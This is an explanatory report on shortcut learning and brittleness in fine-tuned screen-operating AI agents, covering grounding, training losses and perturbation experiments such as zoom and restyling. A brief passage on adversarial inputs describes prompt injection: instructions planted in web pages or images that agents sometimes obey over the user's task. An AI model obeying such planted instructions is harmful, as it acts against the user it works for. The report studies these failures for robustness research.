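# Brittle heuristics in fine-tuned visual agents: failure under adversarial inputs and novel user interfaces

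## How visual agents work and what a shortcut is

A visual agent is an AI model that operates software through the screen, as a person does. It takes in a picture of the screen and an instruction such as "cancel my Tuesday booking", and it outputs clicks and keystrokes. Such agents work in web browsers, on desktop computers and on phones. Older automation tools followed fixed scripts, and, as the survey *Large Language Model-Powered GUI Agents* recounts, people had to keep updating those scripts as layouts changed. (GUI stands for graphical user interface: the windows, buttons and menus through which people use a program.)

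Agents have improved quickly. In *OSWorld* (2024), a benchmark of 369 tasks on a real desktop, the best model working from screenshots alone finished under 6% of the tasks, while people new to the software finished about 72%. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) measured about 70% for Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6. Developers often get such results by fine-tuning, which means training a general model further on recorded screens. Part of the resulting skill may consist of rules tied to those screens, such as where a button usually sits, which would fail if the layout, the app or the image changed.

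### From an instruction to a click

The model controls the computer only through another program. That program takes a screenshot, sends it to the model with the instruction, carries out the action the model returns, and takes a new screenshot. The cycle repeats until the model returns no further action. The documentation for Anthropic's *Computer use tool* calls this the agent loop, and the guides to Google's *Computer use* and OpenAI's *Computer use* describe the same cycle.

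In an example from Google's guide, a user asks for a flight from San Francisco to Hawaii. The model receives a screenshot of a page with a search box and returns a click at x = 450, y = 120, along with a stated intent to click the search box and type the destination. Google's models give click positions on a 1,000 by 1,000 grid regardless of screen size, so the surrounding program has to convert them to pixels. In a window 1,440 pixels wide and 900 high, the click lands 648 pixels from the left edge and 108 from the top. Anthropic's models give positions in screenshot pixels instead.

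Grounding is the step from the words to those two numbers, in which the model finds the place on the screen that an instruction refers to. *GUI-Perturbed* (Wang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) counts a prediction as a hit if it falls anywhere inside the target's rectangle. The hit rate is the share of predictions that do. A hit doesn't show how the model found the target, because the model could output the same (450, 120) whether it located the search box by its label, by its shape, or by where search boxes tend to be.

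Researchers disagree somewhat about which misses count as "grounding errors". *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026), a study of how these agents fail, uses the term only when the model's written reasoning names the right target and the click still misses. If the reasoning names the wrong target, the study classifies the miss as a planning or perception error. Wang and colleagues test one click at a time and count every miss. In one of their examples, a model was told to click the "First Name" text box and instead clicked the words "First Name" above it. Error rates from the two papers therefore don't measure quite the same thing.

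### How one wrong click spreads

Typed text goes wherever the previous click put the keyboard focus. If the click on the search box lands too low, the agent may type the destination into the date field, and the next screenshot will show an incorrectly filled form. The agent may not notice the mistake. Anthropic's documentation warns that Claude sometimes assumes its actions succeeded without checking the result.

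Small error rates add up over a long task. An agent that gets each click right 95% of the time, and never recovers from a miss, would finish only about 36% of tasks that take 20 clicks (0.95²⁰). Real agents sometimes recover. *MatToolBench* (2026), a benchmark built on materials science software, examined recorded runs of one model and found at least one grounding error in about 30% of the runs that used a graphical interface. The agent corrected itself in half of those runs and went too far off course to recover in the rest. In one run, the agent had to set two spectra side by side. It kept misclicking on toolbar icons that looked alike, had 19 data grids open by step 40, and ran out of steps without selecting both spectra.

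Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in a controlled experiment in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*. They took failed runs, had experts find the first mistake, replayed each run up to that mistake plus a set number of further steps, and then let another agent take over. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-Plus finished 55.1% of the tasks when it took over right after the mistake, and 33.5% when it took over five steps later. Bu and colleagues think the later takeovers likely did worse because the run had drifted further from the goal and the record of wrong steps misled the agent's next choice. Both problems grow with every step, so the experiment can't show which matters more.

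Bang and colleagues found that agents seldom return to an earlier, intact state unless told to. Explicit instructions to go back helped general models a good deal but helped specialised interface agents much less. Bang and colleagues suspect that training only on runs that move forward weakens the ability to undo. That is plausible, though the general and specialised models they compared also differ in size and maker. If they are right, a fine-tuned agent could do badly on an unfamiliar screen because it recovers poorly from ordinary mistakes, even if it uses no shortcut.

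### What the agent receives

The plainest input is the screenshot alone. The model gets pixels and has to produce coordinates from them.

Some agents receive an accessibility tree instead of the image or alongside it. This is a text description of the elements on the screen, the kind that screen readers for blind users rely on. The version in *OSWorld* lists each element's type, name, text, position and size, so the agent can ground an action by picking the right line and calculating a point from it.

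A set-of-marks is a screenshot with a numbered box around every clickable element. The model outputs a number, and the program clicks the matching element. *Set-of-Mark Prompting Unleashes Extraordinary Visual Grounding in GPT-4V* (2023) introduced the idea with marks overlaid on regions of ordinary images, so that a model could refer to a region by its mark.

An agent can rely most on remembered click coordinates when the screenshot is its only input. With a set-of-marks, the model chooses a labelled element instead of outputting coordinates, but it can still learn other habits because lists of elements also have regularities. Developers still work on screenshot-only agents because many programs supply a poor accessibility tree or none, and a full tree can be very long.

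### Base models, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

A fine-tuned visual agent starts as a base model, a general model trained on very large amounts of text and images. The base model can usually describe a screenshot and often click on things in it.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the base model to reproduce recorded correct actions. Each example contains an instruction *u*, the history *h*, the current screenshot *o* and the recorded action *a*. Training minimises −log π(*a* | *u*, *h*, *o*), where π is the probability the model gives to the recorded action, so that action becomes more likely. Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *TimeWarp*, call this behaviour cloning and note that web agents trained by reinforcement learning generally go through it first.

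In reinforcement learning, the model tries actions and receives a reward when they succeed. The reward may be for clicking the right element or for completing a whole task, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. Neither method checks why an action was right, so the model can learn shortcuts.

Researchers study the effects of fine-tuning by comparing models that share an ancestor. Wang and colleagues compare Qwen2.5-VL-7B with two of its descendants. UI-TARS-1.5-7B is the Qwen model trained further on interface data, and GTA1-7B is UI-TARS trained further with reinforcement learning. The Qwen model's own training data already included recordings of agents at work, so the comparison is between less and more interface training.

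### Shortcuts

Suppose developers fine-tune an agent on thousands of screens from one booking app, and the "Confirm" button is in the lower right corner of every screen. The agent could learn to find the button that reads "Confirm" and click it, or it could learn to click the lower right corner. Both rules produce the right click on every training screen, and both would pass a test on new screens from the same app, because the button is in the same corner there too. If a redesign then puts "Cancel" in that corner, an agent that learned the corner rule will cancel the booking.

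The corner rule is a shortcut: a rule that gives right answers on the training screens without relying on what makes them right. Some authors call this a "brittle heuristic". The standard account, *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions. It distinguishes them from overfitted rules, which already fail on new examples of the familiar kind. A shortcut works on those examples and fails only when the examples differ in some systematic way. In the paper's toy demonstration, a small network learned to tell stars from moons using pictures in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network easily classified new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance once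 position was no longer tied to shape.

Position can be a useful cue, since confirm buttons cluster in certain places and people look there first. It becomes a problem when an agent gives it more weight than the button's label. A drop in accuracy on a changed screen isn't enough to show this, because the text may be too small to read or the new layout may be harder. Wrong clicks that keep landing where the button used to be are much better evidence.

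### Redesigns, disturbances and attacks

A novel interface is a layout, design, app or control that was not in the agent's training data. The user's goal stays the same, but the way to reach it looks different. For example, Ishmam and Marino gave agents the same goals on websites rebuilt in the styles of different eras.

An ordinary disturbance gets in the agent's way without changing the interface itself, and nobody intends it to make the agent fail. For example, a notification might cover a button, a page might load slowly, or an error message might appear.

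An adversarial input is a screen element or image change chosen to make the agent act wrongly. It might be an instruction on a web page to do something other than the user's task, or a change to a picture too faint for a person to notice. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude sometimes follows commands it finds in web pages or images even when they conflict with the user's instructions.

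Failure rates from these situations are not directly comparable. A test with redesigns or notifications estimates how often an agent fails when the interface changes in ordinary use. An attack test checks whether someone looking for a failure can find one, and they often can, even in a system that is reliable day to day. The causes can also differ. An agent that obeys a sentence planted on the screen has read the screen correctly but followed instructions from the wrong source, which is a different fault from clicking a memorized position.

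### Counting what a change does

To measure the effect of a change, researchers can run each task twice, once on the original screen and once on the altered one, and compare the results pair by pair. Take 100 tasks, of which an agent gets 70 right on the original screens and 70 right on the altered ones. The totals suggest that nothing happened. The pairs might look like this:

| | Right on altered screen | Wrong on altered screen |
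|---|---|---|
| **Right on original screen** | 60 | 10 |
| **Wrong on original screen** | 10 | 20 |

Of the 100 tasks, ten went from right to wrong and ten from wrong to right. The flip rate, the share of pairs whose result changed in either direction, is 20%. The net change, the difference between the two success rates, is zero. The agent is no worse overall, but one result in five changed when something changed that should have made no difference. Some of those flips may be noise. Many models pick their outputs partly at random, so running the original screens twice would also flip a few results. A flip rate is therefore most informative when it can be compared with the rate from a repeat run.

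McNemar's test is used to check whether the two counts of flips differ by more than chance. It leaves out the 80 tasks whose result did not change. If the change has no net effect, each flip is equally likely to be a loss or a gain, so the expected split is ten of each. With 15 losses and 5 gains, the flip rate would still be 20%, but the net change would be a loss of 10 percentage points. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 4% of the time. For 14 losses and 6 gains, the figure is about 12%, which is above the usual 5% threshold.

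Wang and colleagues use this exact coin-toss calculation when there are fewer than 25 flips. For larger numbers they use the standard approximation, (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*), where *b* counts the losses and *c* the gains. A value above 3.84 passes the 5% threshold. A result that doesn't pass may only mean that the test was small. Five losses and no gains, for example, would not pass.

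## How training on fixed screens can produce shortcuts

For single clicks, and leaving out the history, the supervised fine-tuning loss averaged over *N* training examples is

L(π) = −(1/*N*) Σ log π(*aᵢ* | *uᵢ*, *oᵢ*)

Each example contributes one number to the loss, and that number depends only on the probability the model gives the recorded click *aᵢ*, given the instruction *uᵢ* and screenshot *oᵢ*. The model's behavior on screenshots outside the training set does not affect the loss.

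In the booking app, "Confirm" is in the lower right corner of every screen. Suppose one model reads the labels and gives the recorded click a probability of 0.9, while another ignores the labels, favours the corner, and also gives the click 0.9. Both have a loss of −log 0.9, about 0.105, on every example, so the loss does not favour the model that reads the labels. Training on a million more screens from the same app would not change this, and neither would reinforcement learning if the reward depends only on whether the click lands in the correct rectangle.

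According to Geirhos and colleagues, which rule a network learns also depends on its architecture, the training data, the loss and the optimisation method. They note that the usual loss, cross-entropy, encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple rule that works. The formula above is a cross-entropy loss, and its gradient shows why. For each example, the size of the gradient on the correct answer's score is proportional to 1 − π, so it is fifty times smaller when the model gives that answer a probability of 0.99 than when it gives it 0.5. If the model reaches 0.99 by using the corner rule first, little gradient is left to train it to read the label.

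It is less clear which rule a visual agent would learn first than it is for the small network that sorted stars from moons. A base model can usually read a button before fine-tuning begins, so reading may be the easier rule for it. But Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere in a picture, could not have used the location shortcut in their demonstration. A visual agent can't be made insensitive to location in that way, because it has to output a location.

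### A worked example

Buttons in real interfaces sometimes move. Suppose that "Confirm" is in the lower right corner on 95 of 100 training screens, and on the other five it has swapped places with "Cancel" in the lower left. Always clicking the lower right corner scores 95%, compared with 100% for reading the label.

Reading the labels now gives a lower loss than relying on position, but only slightly. A model that gives each corner a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of log 2, or 0.693. A model that ignores the labels and gives the right-hand corner a probability of 0.95 has a loss of −(0.95 log 0.95 + 0.05 log 0.05), or about 0.199. Using position alone therefore cuts the loss by 71%. Three quarters of the remaining loss comes from the five exceptions, and the model can remove that part by memorising those five screens instead of reading them.

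Now suppose a redesign leaves the button in the lower right corner on only 20 screens out of 100.

| Rule | Training screens | New screens, old design | Redesigned screens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click the lower right corner | 95% | about 95% | 20% |
| Click the corner, with the five exceptions memorised | 100% | about 95% | 20% |
| Read the label | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Read the label, but misread 6% of them | 94% | about 94% | about 94% |

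The last row matters because real models misread things. Before the redesign, the imperfect reader scores slightly lower than the corner rule, so a developer choosing between them on a standard test would wrongly pick the corner rule.

An agent may also mix its rules. If it used the corner on half the screens and read the label on the rest, it would score 97.5% before the redesign and 60% after. All its missed clicks would land in the lower right corner.

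### Shortcut learning and underspecification

Geirhos and colleagues used the term "shortcut learning" to group problems previously discussed as dataset bias or the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do sums but was watching its questioner. One of their examples is a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and used how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions. Geirhos and colleagues argue that larger datasets seldom remove opportunities for shortcuts, because the extra data usually contains the same regularity.

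D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, described the tie between rules more formally. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. Such models can behave very differently outside that domain. In vision, medical imaging, language and health records, the researchers trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed. The models did equally well on the ordinary test but performed differently on tests designed to stress them.

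They distinguish this from cases where the shortcut is the best rule available in the training data, such as a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The marks reflected the doctor's judgment, some of which may not have been recoverable from the picture, so a classifier that ignored them would have scored worse. In the booking app, the corner rule and the label rule are equally accurate if the button never moves and the model reads every label correctly. If the button moves on 5% of screens and the model misreads 6% of labels, the corner rule is more accurate.

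Repeated training runs should produce the same fault if the data favours the shortcut, and should differ if the data leaves the choice open. A developer could test this by fine-tuning one base model several times with different seeds and trying each copy on redesigned screens. Varied failures would point to underspecification, but identical failures would be harder to interpret because the redesigned screens might just be difficult.

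### What interface data looks like

Many test sets pair each screenshot with one fixed instruction. Wang and colleagues point out that when the scene never changes, a test can't distinguish a model that has memorised where things tend to appear from one that understands the layout. Training sets often have more than one instruction per screenshot. *Improving GUI Grounding with Explicit Position-to-Coordinate Mapping* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses UGround, a web dataset with about 8 million labelled elements on 775,000 screenshots, or roughly ten per screenshot. A model can't follow ten different instructions for one screenshot by clicking the same spot every time, but it can still learn to click the lower right whenever the instruction mentions "Confirm". To prevent this shortcut, the training data must include the same instruction with the button in different places.

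Repeated layouts make shortcuts more useful. *An Efficient Training Pipeline for Reasoning Graphical User Interface Agents* (Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit, 2025) criticizes automatic pipelines for turning a picture of a spreadsheet into many near-identical examples such as "Click on Cell F42". If the sheet always opens at the same zoom and scroll position, F42 is always at the same pixels. A model could learn to convert the letter and number into coordinates without looking at the grid.

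Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit cut a pool of 4.8 million examples to 12,000. They dropped near-duplicates, examples the base model already solved, and examples whose instruction didn't match the marked element. A model fine-tuned on the small set beat the same model fine-tuned on the unfiltered data in every configuration they compared. This fits the idea that repetition does harm, but the filter also removed wrong labels, so the gain may have come from cleaner data alone. The tests also didn't move anything on the screen.

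Clicks also tend to dominate recorded actions. If 90 of every 100 were clicks, an agent that always clicked would get the type of action right 90% of the time. In *Agent-ScanKit*, Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2025) compared ten agents on a set of Android tasks. The agents did fairly well at clicking and typing, but poorly at going back, returning to the home screen, waiting and declaring a task complete. Cheng and colleagues blame training sets made up mostly of grounding examples, and say that the models overfit to coordinates. That is a reasonable guess, but comparing finished agents can't separate the effect of the mix of actions from the effects of the agents' other differences.

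### Turning a place on the screen into numbers

Most visual agents write their click as text, such as "x=523, y=217". The model first cuts the screenshot into small squares called patches, each with a code for its row and column. During training, it learns how those codes correspond to digits, but the correspondence may not carry over to a larger screen. A button 80% of the way across and 90% of the way down is at (1536, 972) on a 1,920 by 1,080 screen and at (3072, 1944) on a 3,840 by 2,160 screen. A model trained only on the smaller size has never had to write an x above 1920. A fixed coordinate grid like Google's avoids the unfamiliar numbers, but the larger screenshot may still contain more patches than any the model was trained on.

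Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Coordinate Prediction Bias from Positional Encoding Failures*, found that when position codes degrade on high-resolution images, models' errors lean in predictable directions. This suggests that the models fall back on built-in expectations about where things are. The pattern resembles the corner rule, but Tao and colleagues describe it as a problem of multimodal models in general, so it may not come from interface fine-tuning. They also offer a correction that improves accuracy on high-resolution screens without retraining, which suggests that the models already had better position information than they were using.

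Wang, Zhang and colleagues insert extra tokens at regular intervals, like marks on a ruler. Each token carries a pixel coordinate and the position code of the patch at that point. To find a coordinate, the model can look up the nearest mark and add a small offset. With a mark every *s* patches and patches *p* pixels wide, the offset is never more than *s* × *p* pixels. For example, if patches are 28 pixels wide and there is a mark every eight patches, the offset is at most 224 pixels on any screen.

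They tested the ruler on ScreenSpot, a grounding benchmark of 1,272 instructions for phone, desktop and web screens, and on ScreenSpot-Pro, which has 1,581 tasks from 23 professional desktop programs at higher resolutions than the training images. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the ruler instead of without it raised accuracy from 86.8% to 87.7% on ScreenSpot and from 34.6% to 37.2% on ScreenSpot-Pro. The larger gain is on the unfamiliar resolutions, as the argument predicts, but it amounts to about 41 tasks. (The paper's introduction gives the starting point as 31.1%, a figure that matches a different model in its results.)

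*GUI-Actor* (2025) eliminates written coordinates. The model produces a special token and compares it with every patch to give each patch a weight *aᵢ*, and the weights add up to 1. If the target covers four patches, training pushes the model to give each one a quarter of the weight. The agent then clicks in the region with the most weight. This removes the conversion from codes to digits, and a click anywhere on the button counts as correct during training.

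The developers trained GUI-Actor and two coordinate-writing versions from the same base model and data. On ScreenSpot, accuracy was 88.3% for GUI-Actor, 85.1% for the version that wrote a point and 84.4% for the version that wrote a box. On ScreenSpot-Pro, the figures were 40.7%, 15.6% and 13.8%, respectively. During training, the coordinate-writing models' accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro peaked early and then fell, while GUI-Actor's levelled off.

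Resolution probably doesn't explain all of this large difference. ScreenSpot-Pro also uses different software, with toolbars full of specialised icons. The coordinate-writing versions were also weak for their kind. UGround-V1-7B, which writes coordinates and starts from the same base model but uses other training data, scored 31.1% on the same test. Both new methods seem to hold up better on high-resolution professional screens, the ruler by a little and GUI-Actor by an amount that depends heavily on which model it is compared with.

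Neither method favors one of the two rules over the other. A patch in the lower right corner still carries a code for its position, and a model can learn to rely on that code regardless of the button's label. Better coordinates help an agent click the place it has chosen, but it may still have chosen that place for a bad reason.

### Other explanations of a drop

When a fine-tuned agent does worse on a new interface, a shortcut is one of at least five possible causes, and each cause leads to different predictions.

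| Explanation | Base model on the new interface | Where the misses land | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Loses less than the fine-tuned agent | Where the target used to be | Moving the target back |
| The ability was never there | Fails too | On various wrong elements | Teaching the missing skill |
| The new interface is harder | Also loses accuracy | On similar or crowded elements | Simplifying the page |
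| The target is smaller or less legible | Also loses accuracy | Near the target, or on lookalikes | Enlarging the image |
| Fine-tuning erased general skills | Does better than the fine-tuned agent | In no particular place | Gentler or more varied training |

Comparing a fine-tuned agent with its base model can't show whether fine-tuning taught a shortcut or erased skills, because the base model would be expected to hold up better in either case. Researchers can tell the two apart by looking at where the agent's misses land, or by moving the target without changing its size, wording or surroundings. Zooming a page out both moves and shrinks the targets, so either change could explain a failure. A more direct test is to erase a target and check whether the agent still clicks the empty spot.

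A low score does not prove that a model lacks an ability. Qwen2-VL-7B, the base model for GUI-Actor, scored 1.6% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a benchmark of professional software. When GUI-Actor's developers froze the whole model and trained only a new output component, the score rose to 22.9%. Much of the information needed to find the targets was already in the model, but it could not turn that information into a correct click.

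An agent's accuracy can drop sharply on a new interface because the interface is harder, even if the agent has learned no shortcut. On ScreenSpot-Pro, GUI-Actor found 55.8% of the text targets but only 16.4% of the icons, so a redesign that replaced words with unlabelled icons could sharply lower an agent's score even if every button stayed in place. One way to check is to also train on the new design and test on the old. Accuracy should fall in both directions if the agent learns positions, but only from old to new if the new design is simply harder.

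The best evidence here for erased skills comes from Liu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual GUI Agents*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B on phone data, then desktop data, then web data, and tested it after each stage. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 72.1% on ScreenSpot. After the phone stage, its score fell to 42.3% with SeeClick's supervised method, and to 61.0% even with GUI-Actor's method, which does not write out coordinates.

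Accuracy on phone targets with text also fell, from 90.2% to 52.7% with SeeClick and to 74.4% with GUI-Actor's method. A shortcut learned from phone layouts should do the least damage on phones, so this drop looks more like a general loss of skill than a rule about where buttons sit. Unfinished training could also explain it, at least for GUI-Actor's method, whose new output part starts untrained. That method's accuracy on the same phone targets rose to 91.2% after the desktop stage.

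Two reinforcement learning methods scored close to the base model after the phone stage, at 71.4% and 72.2%. Liu and colleagues added a reward for spreading guesses across the screen, to stop the model from settling on one task's coordinates. This raised the second method's score after all three stages from 77.1% to 81.7%. Without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the final score fell back to 77.1%, which suggests that keeping old skills mattered about as much as discouraging fixed positions.

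## Zoomed pages and spatial instructions: the GUI-Perturbed experiment

A website redesign may change colours, sizes, wording and positions all at once, so it is hard to tell which change made an agent fail. In April 2026, Wang and colleagues published an experiment that separated some of these changes. They took 390 steps from recorded web tasks, each with one correct element to click. They altered the page or the wording of the instruction, kept the correct element the same, and measured how often three related models still clicked it.

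The method, domain randomisation, comes from robotics and computer vision. Models trained only on simulated images often do badly with real ones, so developers vary the simulated scenes at random. They hope the real world will then look to the model like one more variation, as the blog post *domain randomization* (2019) explains. The first papers on the idea appeared in 2016 and 2017. *Quantifying the Use of Domain Randomization* describes it as an inexpensive way to bridge the gap between synthetic and real images.

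The choice of what to vary can greatly affect a model's accuracy. In a case NVIDIA describes, the company Trimble trained a door detector on synthetic rooms. The detector's average precision on real images rose from 5% to 87% as developers tuned the door textures, lighting and object placement. Wang and colleagues first used domain randomisation to test which variations cause wrong clicks, and later to generate training data.

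### Four versions of each page

The experiment's program, GUI-DR, works on saved copies of web pages from Mind2Web, a collection of recorded web tasks. The test used four versions of each page: the original, a restyled version, one at 70% browser zoom, and one with smaller text.

Each step also had two instructions. A direct instruction names the target, as in "Click on 'Egypt'". A relational instruction describes where the target is, as in "Click on the link to the left of 'Side effects'". The experiment tested the models on both kinds, with and without written reasoning before the click.

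The experiment tested three models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and its descendants UI-TARS-1.5-7B and GTA1-7B, with two kinds of instruction and two reasoning modes. Each of the 12 configurations covered 390 steps, giving 4,680 pairs of results for each altered version of the page. The accuracies below are averages over the two reasoning modes.

| Model | Direct, original page | Direct, 70% zoom | Relational, original page | Relational, 70% zoom |
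|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 86.9% | 83.6% | 45.0% | 40.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 91.0% | 84.9% | 35.0% | 29.6% |
| GTA1 | 92.8% | 89.2% | 65.8% | 57.8% |

### Instructions that describe a position

Relational wording lowered Qwen's score by 42 points, UI-TARS's by 56 and GTA1's by 27. Ordinary benchmarks barely reveal this weakness. The three models score within four points of each other on ScreenSpot-v2, a corrected version of ScreenSpot, but up to 31 points apart on relational instructions.

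UI-TARS did better than Qwen on direct instructions and ten points worse on relational ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that supervised training on interface data can improve the matching of names to elements while damaging spatial reasoning. This pattern could arise if the model learned to click whatever the instruction names, a shortcut that works well when nearly all training instructions name their target. Told to click the link to the left of "Side effects", such a model would click "Side effects". Counting how many relational misses landed on the named landmark would test this. In the only such miss the paper illustrates, the model's reasoning correctly named the target, a link called "Interactions", but the model clicked a link to the right of "Side effects" rather than "Side effects" itself.

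The models may also be bad at spatial relations, whatever their training. Jahin and Parvez (2026), in *GUI-Primitives*, tested 19 models on 994 relational instructions. The instructions came in pairs that used the same screenshot and landmark but opposite relations, such as left and right, so the correct element differed. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, got about 31% right. Since general models share this weakness, interface fine-tuning can't be its only cause.

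Their results also give some evidence against the idea that interface training damages this skill. OS-Atlas, an interface-trained relative of Qwen2-VL, scored 10.1%, and Qwen2-VL scored 3.8%. Both scores are very low, but the interface-trained model scored higher, the opposite of what happened between Qwen2.5-VL and UI-TARS.

Jahin and Parvez found that most wrong clicks hit neither of the two candidate elements. When a click did hit a candidate, it hit the correct one 82% to 90% of the time for left/right, above/below, nearest/farthest and first/second, but only at close to chance for inside/outside and visible/hidden. So for several relations, the models seemed to apply the relation correctly but fail to locate the candidates.

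That explanation fits Wang and colleagues' results less well. Their models clicked about 90% of the same targets correctly when the instruction named them, so the targets were neither too small nor too hard to recognise. The models failed somewhere between reading the relation and choosing the element. The real screenshots in GUI-Primitives were much harder, and every model scored close to zero under strict marking. This may be why the most common failure there was not finding any candidate.

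Some relational instructions may have more than one reasonable answer, since a page can have several buttons above a date. Even in GUI-Primitives, five human annotators rejected 11 of the 196 items they checked. Ambiguity would lower every model's score, but it can't explain the gap between GTA1, which got 65.8% of the instructions right, and UI-TARS, which got 35.0%.

Written reasoning helped UI-TARS, narrowing the gap between its direct and relational scores from 63.3 points to 48.7. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that the picture contains the necessary information and the model fails to use it unless it works through the relation in words. If so, the failure seems more like a bad habit than a complete lack of the ability. But Jahin and Parvez gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B a prompt that spelled out the relation, and its accuracy rose by only half a point. GTA1, whose training rewarded bare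 coordinates, did worse with reasoning in every condition.

The two studies also found opposite differences between left and right. Wang and colleagues' models were more accurate on "right" than on "left" or "above". In GUI-Primitives, among clicks that hit one of the two candidates, 97% were correct for "left of" and 72% for "right of". A simple preference for one side of the screen could explain both results only if it differed between the two sets of models and pages.

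### Why a 70% zoom might cause errors

Zooming out to 70% lowered accuracy by 3 to 8 points. The loss was statistically significant in nine of the 12 configurations. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models store absolute positions at a fixed scale, and that zooming breaks these memorised associations.

Zooming a page out to 70% shrinks its elements as well as moving them. A button 100 pixels wide and 30 high becomes 70 by 21, which is 49% of its former area. A model that tends to click 12 pixels below a button's centre would hit the original button, whose lower edge is 15 pixels from the centre, but miss the zoomed one, where that distance is only 10.5 pixels. A window of fixed size also shows about twice as much of the page at 70% zoom, so there may be more similar-looking elements to confuse with the target.

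The locations of the missed clicks would help to separate these explanations. Wang and colleagues say they saw models click on elements that occupied the target's old position, which would suggest a memorised position, but they don't report how often this happened. Their leading example doesn't clearly fit, because a matching label is enough to explain the mistake. On a flight-booking page, UI-TARS clicked the correct "View Deal" button for a particular flight, but after the zoom it clicked a fake "View Deal" button in an advertisement.

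If interface training taught the models a shortcut, the zoom should also hurt them more than the base model. With direct instructions, UI-TARS lost 6.2 points to the zoom and Qwen lost 3.3. That 2.9-point gap is in the expected direction but could be chance, because each loss has a standard error of about 1.3 points, judging by the number of flips. GTA1, which had the most interface training, lost 3.6 points on direct instructions, almost the same as Qwen. On relational instructions it lost 7.9 points, the most of the three.

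*Spatially Stable GUI Grounding via Zoom Consistency Loss* offers another explanation for these errors. Its experiments suggest that models capture the target's appearance well enough but can't keep a stable focus on it in a cluttered, high-resolution screenshot. This instability would cause errors on small, crowded elements even in a model that had not memorised button positions. The paper proposes a training loss that encourages consistency under zoom.

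### Restyling changed many answers but not the score

The paired counts look quite different for zooming and restyling.

| Change to the page | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Flip rate | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% zoom | 485 | 241 | 15.5% | 5.2 points |
| Restyling | 378 | 320 | 14.9% | 1.2 points |

Restyling changed nearly as many results as zooming did, but almost half of the changes were improvements. Only one of the 12 restyling configurations showed a significant loss: Qwen, the model with the least interface training, dropped 2.8 points on direct instructions. With 12 tests at the 5% level, one false positive would be unsurprising.

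Applying McNemar's formula to the pooled counts gives about 81 for the zoom and 4.7 for restyling, both above the 3.84 threshold for significance. But the formula assumes that the pairs are independent, and here the same 390 steps appear 12 times, so one page that becomes confusing when restyled could account for several flips. A very cautious correction is to divide all the counts by 12. The zoom then has about 40 losses against 20 gains, which gives a value of 6 and is still significant. Restyling has about 32 losses against 27 gains, which is far from significant.

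Wang and colleagues warn that an agent built on fixed visual habits is "one redesign away from failure". The restyling result weakens that claim. If the models had relied heavily on the usual look of a page, a new look should have caused many more losses than gains. A real redesign might still do more damage, because it can also move buttons, rename them or put them in menus, changes the experiment didn't test.

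The flips suggest that individual clicks are unstable, but some of the instability probably has little to do with style. Smaller text had no significant effect in any configuration, but it still flipped about 11% of Qwen's results and 10.5% of UI-TARS's. For UI-TARS, 85 results got better and 79 got worse. Running the models twice on the original pages would show how much of the 15% is ordinary noise.

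### Eight kinds of mistake

Wang and colleagues also sorted individual failures into eight kinds, two of which look like shortcuts. In "text matching bias", the model clicks words that match the instruction without checking that they belong to the right control, as in the "First Name" example. In "visual confusion", it relies on shape, colour or position. For example, one model that was told to type "bed sheets queen" into a search box chose a pale button with faint text.

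Three kinds of error are spatial. In "click region errors", the model picks the right element but clicks beside it, as happened with a "Done" button. In "location hallucinations", the model reasons correctly but gives the wrong coordinates. One model described "Notifications" as the item between "Privacy and data" and "Security and logins", then clicked somewhere else. In the third kind, the model misapplies directions, as in the "Side effects" example.

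The remaining kinds of failure involve the instruction or the reasoning. One model was told to click "Egypt" but chose the dropdown arrow beside it. Another was told to click the button above a date, and wrote in its reasoning that a heart-shaped button would save an activity to the user's favourites, though the instruction didn't mention favourites. In the last kind, "reasoning drift", written reasoning makes the click worse. One model wrote that the "Verizon" image was at the bottom of the product details, then clicked an unrelated image at the bottom of the screen.

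Wang and colleagues say that spatial failures are the most common. They chose representative examples rather than counting failures in a random sample, so their list can't show what share of the mistakes came from shortcuts. Several kinds of failure would also need different remedies. For instance, more varied page designs might reduce visual confusion but would do little for a model that finds the right element and outputs the wrong coordinates.

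### Why the three models are hard to compare

Wang and colleagues interpret the three relational scores (45.0%, 35.0% and 65.8%) as evidence that supervised training harmed spatial reasoning and reinforcement learning repaired it. They describe UI-TARS-1.5 as trained on about 50 billion tokens of interface data, using supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour better answers over worse ones. GTA1 adds reinforcement learning with a reward for correct clicks.

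The drop from 45.0% to 35.0% can't be attributed to supervised training alone. ByteDance Seed (2025), the group that makes UI-TARS, credited reinforcement learning with significant improvements in UI-TARS-1.5. The figure of 50 billion tokens in *UI-TARS* (2025) is for the original UI-TARS models, which started from the older Qwen2-VL.

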